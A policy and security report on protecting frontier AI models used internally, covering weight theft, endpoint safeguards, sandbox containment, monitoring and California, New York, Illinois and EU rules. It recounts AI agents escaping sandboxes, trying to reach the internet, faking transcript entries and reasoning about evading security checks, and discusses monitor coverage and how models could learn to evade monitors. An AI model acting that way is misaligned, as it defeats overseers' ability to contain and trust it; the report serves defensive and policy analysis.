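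The limit on outgoing data has to cover the whole network, because a hundred connections at 100 kilobytes a second add up to 10 megabytes a second. Someone also has to notice the traffic. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time, until it would be very hard for a thief to finish the theft before being detected. It also found that setting the limits forced it to learn what data was leaving its systems and why.

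Egress control does nothing against someone who only sends requests to a running model, because the weights stay where they are and the answers leave through a connection that the developer has to keep open for its users. The answers are also small. Anthropic sets its threshold for a successful distillation attack at roughly 10,000 transcripts. If each takes up 20 kilobytes, they total about 200 megabytes, which could leave in about 33 minutes even at 100 kilobytes a second.

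RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some research methods. A rival with the right methods might train a similar model without stealing any weights.

A developer can also protect only the copies it knows about. After the July attack, OpenAI tried to shut down every model in the family responsible. Staff reported that all work with these models had stopped by 23 July, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down one more checkpoint, which had been receiving little traffic. The company moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

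An intruder may replace a model instead of stealing it, as happened at Prime Intellect. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates, describes a prototype that checks whether answers come from a specific set of weights. Such a check could have exposed the swap at Prime Intellect within minutes instead of days, if the intruder could not also tamper with the check. Anthropic also began digitally signing its internal token traffic, and by October 2026 the signatures had revealed one rare, harmless fault.

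### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for the protection of weights comes from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, published by RAND, an American research organisation. Each level describes the attackers that a system can probably stop. The researchers identified 38 ways to attack the weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the testing firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

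| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the world's leading hacking organisations, mostly those of states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

Even the highest security level, SL5, does not guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn SL5 into detailed requirements, defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" operations by attackers with the resources of a state and expertise years ahead of anything public.

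Anthropic uses its own scale, and its current standard is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten other groups of similar ability. The nearest RAND level is SL3, but ASL-3 appears to cover fewer insiders. Anthropic's 2025 definition includes only insiders who have no access to systems that process the weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it, counts as a "sophisticated" insider and is out of scope, even though these are the employees to whom two-person approval applies.

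The standard had not changed by August 2026. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said that month that no frontier developer, including itself, could reliably stop the attackers the standard excludes. In its plan from the same month, OpenAI lists many controls but does not claim that they meet a RAND level.

Anthropic originally justified the exclusion by saying that tests should confirm that the model would add little to what such attackers could already do. That was more plausible in 2025, when the main concern was help with weapons for people with basic technical training. A state that stole Mythos 5 would have a model that is unusually good at hacking and could run it without filters. Mowshowitz considers the exclusion unacceptable and writes that the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad.

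Anthropic expects model theft to become harder to prevent. New data centres give attackers more targets, and models are getting better at hacking faster than defences are improving. Anthropic's stricter customer checks and defences against distillation also make theft more attractive by comparison.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND report's lead author, Nevo, proposes a national effort to reach the top level. Anthropic has taken some steps in that direction. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks, which have no connection to the outside, would be feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done less to bring physical security to the same level.

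Anthropic aims to finish its broad programme to harden its systems by 1 July 2027. The company thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, so weights that valuable could exist before the programme ends.

### The endpoint

Controls at the endpoint determine who can send requests to which version, and with which safeguards. The simplest control is a separate permission for each person and version.

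In the 2026 incidents, agents exchanged messages using a login credential that OpenAI had given to many research workloads for its internal software service. They later exploited a flaw to turn it into an administrator's credential. When many users share a credential, a developer can't easily tell who did what, or cut off one user without cutting off the rest. OpenAI stopped giving new workloads the credential in early July.

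The contractors' stolen key gave access to models unrelated to their assignments. It would not have worked on Mythos Preview if it had been valid only for the version they were rating. A short lifetime would also have helped, since the key gave access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic already requires holders of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. Expiry does not fix the flaw that exposed a key, but the thief has to exploit that flaw again whenever a key expires, and each attempt is another chance to detect the theft.

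Safeguards also need to be on by default. On Anthropic's vendor platforms, a single setting meant for internal use switched off the biology filters for eleven months. In a similar case, an employee's agent deleted other people's computing jobs. Old instructions had caused the agent to start further agents without permission checks, although nobody had decided that this task needed the checks turned off. Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have prevented this.

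On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it was building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its new standard. It did not explain how the controls would work. The obvious design would give every employee the protected version by default and require a logged request to use another.

Some people need an exemption from safeguards. To get one under Anthropic's rules from 2025, a customer must have an established relationship with the company, prove that it is a legitimate organisation, meet basic security requirements and have a record of following the usage policy. The exemption covers only certain classifiers. Anthropic continues to monitor the customer and can turn the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse.

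The published rules do not mention an expiry date for exemptions, although permission to access weights lapses automatically. Exemptions should probably lapse too, because employees leave, projects end and a customer's security can get worse. The log of an exemption also has to be independent of the setting that grants the exemption. On the vendor platforms it was not, so granting an exemption stopped the alerts as well as the blocks.

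A developer can look for such faults by testing its own endpoints. OpenAI is adding automated probers, programs that regularly check whether its controls work. To test a filter, a prober could send a request that the classifier should block and raise an alarm if an answer comes back.

Counting alerts would be another useful check. When Claude Sonnet 5 later searched the vendor conversations, it marked 1,197 as high risk, or between three and four a day over eleven months. The original classifiers might have flagged more or fewer, but if a platform that size normally produces a few alerts a day, several weeks with none would be a good reason to investigate.

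Vendors' staff are harder to screen because there are so many of them. Companies that host Anthropic's models have to keep audit logs, run penetration tests and protect against insiders. These requirements suit a cloud provider better than a temporary workforce of about 50,000 people. Checking every rater's background thoroughly would be slow and expensive. It would be cheaper to keep the biology filters on for nearly all raters and thoroughly check only the red-teamers who need the filters off. Background checks cannot reveal everyone's intentions, so a reviewer would still need to read some of the red-teamers' conversations.

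### The test environment

When a hacking test runs without filters, the test environment has to contain the model. OpenAI's sandboxes had more than one barrier. On 9 July, one agent took full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got out through the internal software service, which had become a way around both barriers.

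OpenAI's August plan is meant to remove such detours. High-risk model code must run inside a virtual machine, with one set of network limits at the sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster. Programs inside should not be able to change those limits. High-risk work has no direct or indirect internet access, except through a cached service when a task needs it. OpenAI also removed the software service from this research system.

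Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Over the following month, it moved high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes and used its own pre-release models to search the sandboxes for weaknesses. It also asked every organisation that tests pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, most of which address a failure from the summer.

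| Practice for outside testers | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Use a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API, and check it before every test | Anthropic and its partner had left machines online by mistake |
| Before testing, have the model try to escape under close supervision | OpenAI's agents found flaws that its staff did not know about |
| Confirm that each task can be solved | Apparently impossible tasks led OpenAI's agents to look for other ways to succeed |
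| State the permitted targets and actions, and phrase limits as instructions | Claude had been told that it had no internet access, which was false |
| Monitor reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that leaves its scope | About three months passed before anyone noticed Anthropic's first breach |

The practices allow internet access in some tests. In those cases, Anthropic works with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds. At the end of August, the practices did not yet cover partners who use Mythos 5 for defensive work, although that model also runs without cyber safeguards. Anthropic was preparing separate rules for those partners.

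Anthropic's own live monitor is a new classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic needed a modified version for training, because a model that loses its reward whenever a monitor catches it could learn to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the behaviour.

Someone also needs the power to stop a run and a clear rule for using it. OpenAI's staff saw a warning on 27 June and let the test continue. Under the August plan, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something. If they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. A fast agent could do a lot of damage in that hour, so OpenAI was working on a system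 that would end a test automatically if nobody responded, and on tools to halt every test of a given type at once.

Anthropic's classifier acts sooner than OpenAI's procedure because it does not wait for a person. But a false alarm can end a valid test, so OpenAI's procedure may be better for ambiguous cases. A developer could immediately block clear violations, such as a connection to an unknown outside system, and leave the rest to human judgement.

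### Do the controls work?

Most of the evidence comes from the developers. Anthropic searched records of its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had exploited badly configured sandboxes, though none of these cases compromised an outside system. These findings are moderately reassuring about the sandboxes, but the search depended on automated monitors and covered only internal tests, while the known breaches happened in an outside firm's environments.

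The office of US Representative Casar published a follow-up letter listing questions that Anthropic had not fully answered. These included whether the company could now confirm that the three incidents it reported in July were the only ones, and which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

Outside audits may not reveal that a safeguard is missing. By May 2025 Anthropic held several recognised security certifications, some of which required audits, and outside experts had suggested improvements to its ASL-3 design. The gap on the vendor platforms still opened that month and went unnoticed. General security audits assess whether a company manages its systems responsibly, and may never check whether a particular filter is running at a particular endpoint.

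Anthropic also uses penetration tests, which are more direct, but has not published detailed results for the controls on its weights. Its August Risk Report lists ten of these controls and attaches caveats to six. The public version leaves out the caveats and does not show which six controls they apply to, according to ai.rud.is. Hiding weaknesses from attackers is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how strong the controls are.

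Public evidence about monitoring is better, but mixed. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in February and March 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Mowshowitz notes that none was as severe as those the company already knew about, which is only partly reassuring.

Up to July, Anthropic's monitor also read only 0.2% of the requests in some internal traffic that involved tools. If the monitor picked requests at random, it had about an 18% chance (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰) of reading at least one of 100 such requests from an agent. A later stage of the system removes false alarms so that researchers can read the roughly 50 most worrying cases each week. It cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two of the categories tested it also discarded most of the real alarms, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring,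 so current coverage should be better.

Automated attacks could make testing more frequent. Anthropic built a system that looks for jailbreaks and compared it with the people in its bug bounty, using eight questions and three generations of biology classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The result shows that Anthropic can find weaknesses faster, but it doesn't show that few remain. The system also can't reveal an endpoint where the classifier is off unless somebody runs it there.

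OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings about the July attack. The claim that the new monitoring would have raised the alarm a day early is still OpenAI's own calculation. Anthropic planned an independent review by METR. The most useful review would test the controls while they are running. For example, reviewers could place a harmless but forbidden target outside a sandbox and measure how long it takes someone to stop a model that goes after it.

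### The cost in research speed

Security takes people away from other work. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees had security or closely related jobs. In spring 2026 the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. The teams could return only after meeting set criteria, which most had done by early summer.

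The incidents caused further delays. Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August. It also stopped outside cyber tests of its pre-release models until the new practices were in place. At first, OpenAI cut off all outbound network access from the affected research system. Researchers' programs often need to download other software, so such a block interrupts ordinary experiments as well as dangerous ones.

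Some of the slowdown is permanent, because researchers have to wait for a colleague's approval, request network access case by case and sometimes repeat a test that a false alarm ended. Anthropic built its isolated prototype largely to measure the slowdown but has not published a figure, so nobody outside the company can tell whether SL5 would slow research by a few per cent or by half.

Security projects also compete for staff. Anthropic postponed the prototype's deadline from May to September 2026 so that the people working on it could fix more immediate weaknesses first. This was probably the right order, since the known failures of 2026 came from shared credentials, wrong settings and forgotten instructions, which can be fixed without an isolated data centre.

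Weak controls also delay research. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped training and using the research model responsible and every model derived from it.

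## What do laws and company policies require?

Many model versions without safeguards are never released, so a rule that applies only once a model is released doesn't cover them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws on frontier models, and each covers at least some work before release. The three state laws don't mention models without safeguards, so whether they cover one depends on their general definitions.

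### The state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first law to require outside safety audits. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though some Illinois duties start a year later.

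The three laws share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Each defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A helpful-only variant of such a model therefore counts, because its total includes the original training. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", companies that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

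California requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, which means making it available to a third party. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York has the same exception, and Illinois extends it to research. Testers and contractors can therefore use a model for months before any public report is due.

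Other duties start earlier. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it protects unreleased weights and how it decides whether to use a model extensively in house. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of those risks, normally every three months. The laws do not require specific tests or safeguards.

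New York and Illinois also require a large developer to register before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, even if it never releases the model. The bill published by the New York State Senate (2026) sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file. The filing covers owners, addresses and contacts, but does not have to describe the model's safeguards.

### The European rules

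The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models placed on the EU market. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework.

The code also covers some internal use. It requires developers to describe how a model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models (quoted in Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). These duties may not apply to a model that its developer never puts on the EU market.

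Developers send their EU reports to regulators, but California requires them to publish much of the equivalent information (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The exception is California's summaries on internal use, which developers send only to the state.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
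| Main duties apply to | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market |
| Security | Published practices for protecting unreleased weights | Same as California | Same as California, from 2028 | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its hardware |
| Internal use | Covered by the framework; summary to the state every three months | Same as California | Summary every three months; framework from 2028 | Described in a report to the AI Office |
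| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

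California's maximum penalty is $1 million, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. A 3% penalty for the same company would be $15 million. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments cut the state's maximum from $10 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

The state rules may change because the US administration has promoted a single federal law to replace separate state ones. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

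### What companies promise

The state laws depend heavily on developers' own frameworks, because a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its published promises. The best-known frameworks did set some conditions for internal use in their 2025 versions:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy applied its deployment standards to employees as well as customers. The 2026 version added regular Risk Reports, which also cover models that only staff use.
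- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development for any model at the "Critical" level, even if the company never released it. At the lower "High" level, the safeguards against misuse were mainly a condition of external release.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.
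- Meta's Frontier AI Framework restricted a high-risk model to a core research team. For a critical-risk model, Meta promised to stop development and limit access to a small number of experts.

Most of these conditions apply only after the developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold. A model that has not been fully tested, or that performs badly in tests, could be in wide internal use before then.

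*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the frameworks of 12 companies. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. One researcher made the first assessment in each area, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

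Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median score was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new research. The frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

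These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment to share test results. The benchmark is also demanding, and SaferAI based it on a proposal it had helped develop. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check for bias. Anthropic's score applies to its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced.

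Internal deployment was not one of the study's four areas, but the finding about vague language is relevant to it. A company that promises to run a particular filter on every internal endpoint can be penalised for failing to do so, while one that promises only "appropriate" safeguards faces much less risk of a penalty. The state laws could therefore encourage vaguer promises, although they also make it harder to weaken a commitment quietly, because developers must publish a justification within 30 days when they materially change a framework.

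Where no such law applies, a framework is only a voluntary promise. The 12 companies published theirs under commitments from the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

### Would any rule have caught the vendor-platform gap?

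From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms its contractors used. SB 53 was in force for only the last few months of that period, and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. Even if all three laws had applied from the start, they would probably not have prevented this gap.

None of the three laws requires a developer to run a particular filter. California requires a large developer to describe its safeguards in a framework and then follow it, so the missing classifiers would have broken that rule only if they broke a promise in the framework. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, so a regulator might have to decide which document contained the binding promise. SaferAI's researchers note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

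Illinois's yearly audits, which begin in 2028, would have offered the best chance of detecting the fault. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must assess the company's internal controls and can see unredacted documents. The clause on controls mentions contractors as well as employees. But an auditor who only read documents could have concluded that the filters were working, because Anthropic believed they were. To find the fault, someone had to send test requests through the vendor platforms or ask why those platforms produced no alerts, and the law does not specifically require either.

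California's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from those protections before passing the bill, so they would not cover a contractor who reported that a model answered questions it should not have. Illinois also limits its protections to employees with such responsibilities, and New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

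The gap also would not have counted as a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report. The definition, essentially the same in all three states, covers access to or theft of weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Anthropic found no harm of this kind, and the contractors never had the weights. The stolen key to Mythos Preview falls outside the definition for the same reasons.

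The definition excludes the theft of a frontier model's weights until it results in a death or injury, so the thief might have the model for months before the theft becomes reportable. California's whistleblower rules use a slightly broader definition that includes damage to property, but it still requires some harm to have happened.

It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report its attack on Hugging Face. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents reasoned about evading security checks, and some faked entries in their transcripts during a test of hacking ability. Regulators would have to judge whether this was serious enough to require a report. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public cannot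 use that law to find out whether OpenAI filed one.

California might have learned about the vendor platforms from the quarterly summaries after Anthropic discovered the problem, depending on whether contractors' work counts as "internal use", a term that SB 53 does not define. Contractors who rate answers are helping to develop a model, so their use probably isn't deployment, but they work for other companies, so it could fail to count as internal use too. Even if it did count, the summary would have been confidential.

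California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic later raised a rating from its first Risk Report, but the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. It therefore does little to uncover honest mistakes.

The EU duties applied for most of the eleven months. A report under the code could have described the contractors' work, but it would not have revealed a fault the developer did not know about. The public learned of the gap about four months after the filters started working, from a Risk Report that Anthropic published under its own policy. In this case, that policy led to more public disclosure than any of the laws would clearly have required.

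### Should the law cover internal use?

The case for regulating internal use is strong because developers' staff often get the most capable models first. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Rules that applied only after public release would not have covered either case.

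In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues add that a model used for AI research could tamper with safety studies, plant flaws in code or corrupt the training data of later models. Outsiders can test a public model, but they usually know only what the developer tells them about an internal one.

The researchers compiled a list of useful disclosures from earlier studies and from what developers already publish, then considered the benefits and risks of each. They did not test whether such reports make companies safer. They would give priority to four kinds of information:

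- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- which safeguards apply to internal models
- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and by what method

They propose a new report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. Their longer list includes the approximate number of employees with access but omits contractors. A regulator that adopted the list should add contractors, because the vendor-platform gap affected them.

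One objection is cost. Charnock and colleagues did not measure it, but they expect most of the work to come at the start, when a developer has to list its internal models and set up a reporting process. Later reports could reuse existing test results and other documents. The list could also help a developer find every model it needs to shut down after an incident. OpenAI at first overlooked a running checkpoint when it shut down the models behind the July attack.

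Requiring a new report for every small update could still become a burden, and staff might rush the reports. The paper suggests matching a report's length to the change in risk. A developer could briefly confirm its last assessment when little had changed and write a full report after a large jump in ability.

Deciding how much to disclose is harder. A detailed account of a monitoring system could help attackers, or a misaligned model, evade it. If competitors learned that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research, they could also feel pressure to do the same. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies publish short summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outside experts. State laws already allow redactions, but developers must describe the general nature of what they redact where they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

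Confidential reports protect secrets but limit public scrutiny, and a regulator may lack the staff or expertise to check them. Outside inspection can help. For example, METR has assessed the risks of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to each company's most capable internal models. A developer that has to disclose every problem it finds may also prefer not to look for problems, and outside inspection reduces that incentive.

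The hardest part of writing a rule may be deciding what counts as a separate version. Suppose a developer plans to use 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and saves a checkpoint after 40% of them. The checkpoint has used 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations, so it is probably not yet a "frontier model" under the state laws, although the company already counts as a frontier developer. A distilled copy could also stay below the threshold if regulators count only the operations used to train the copy itself, even if it has many of the original model's abilities.

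The state laws require a new public report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a model, but they don't specify whether switching off a filter outside the weights is a modification. Fable and Mythos, for example, have the same weights but different filters. If switching off a filter is a modification, an engineer could create a new version by changing one setting, but if it isn't, a developer could remove an important safeguard without triggering a new report.

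Regulators could avoid much of this difficulty by asking for a list of configurations. Each entry would identify the weights, the missing safeguards and the people or systems with access. Hundreds of checkpoints used only in automated tests could share one entry. A platform where thousands of contractors talk to a model would need its own entry and evidence from a recent test that its filters work.
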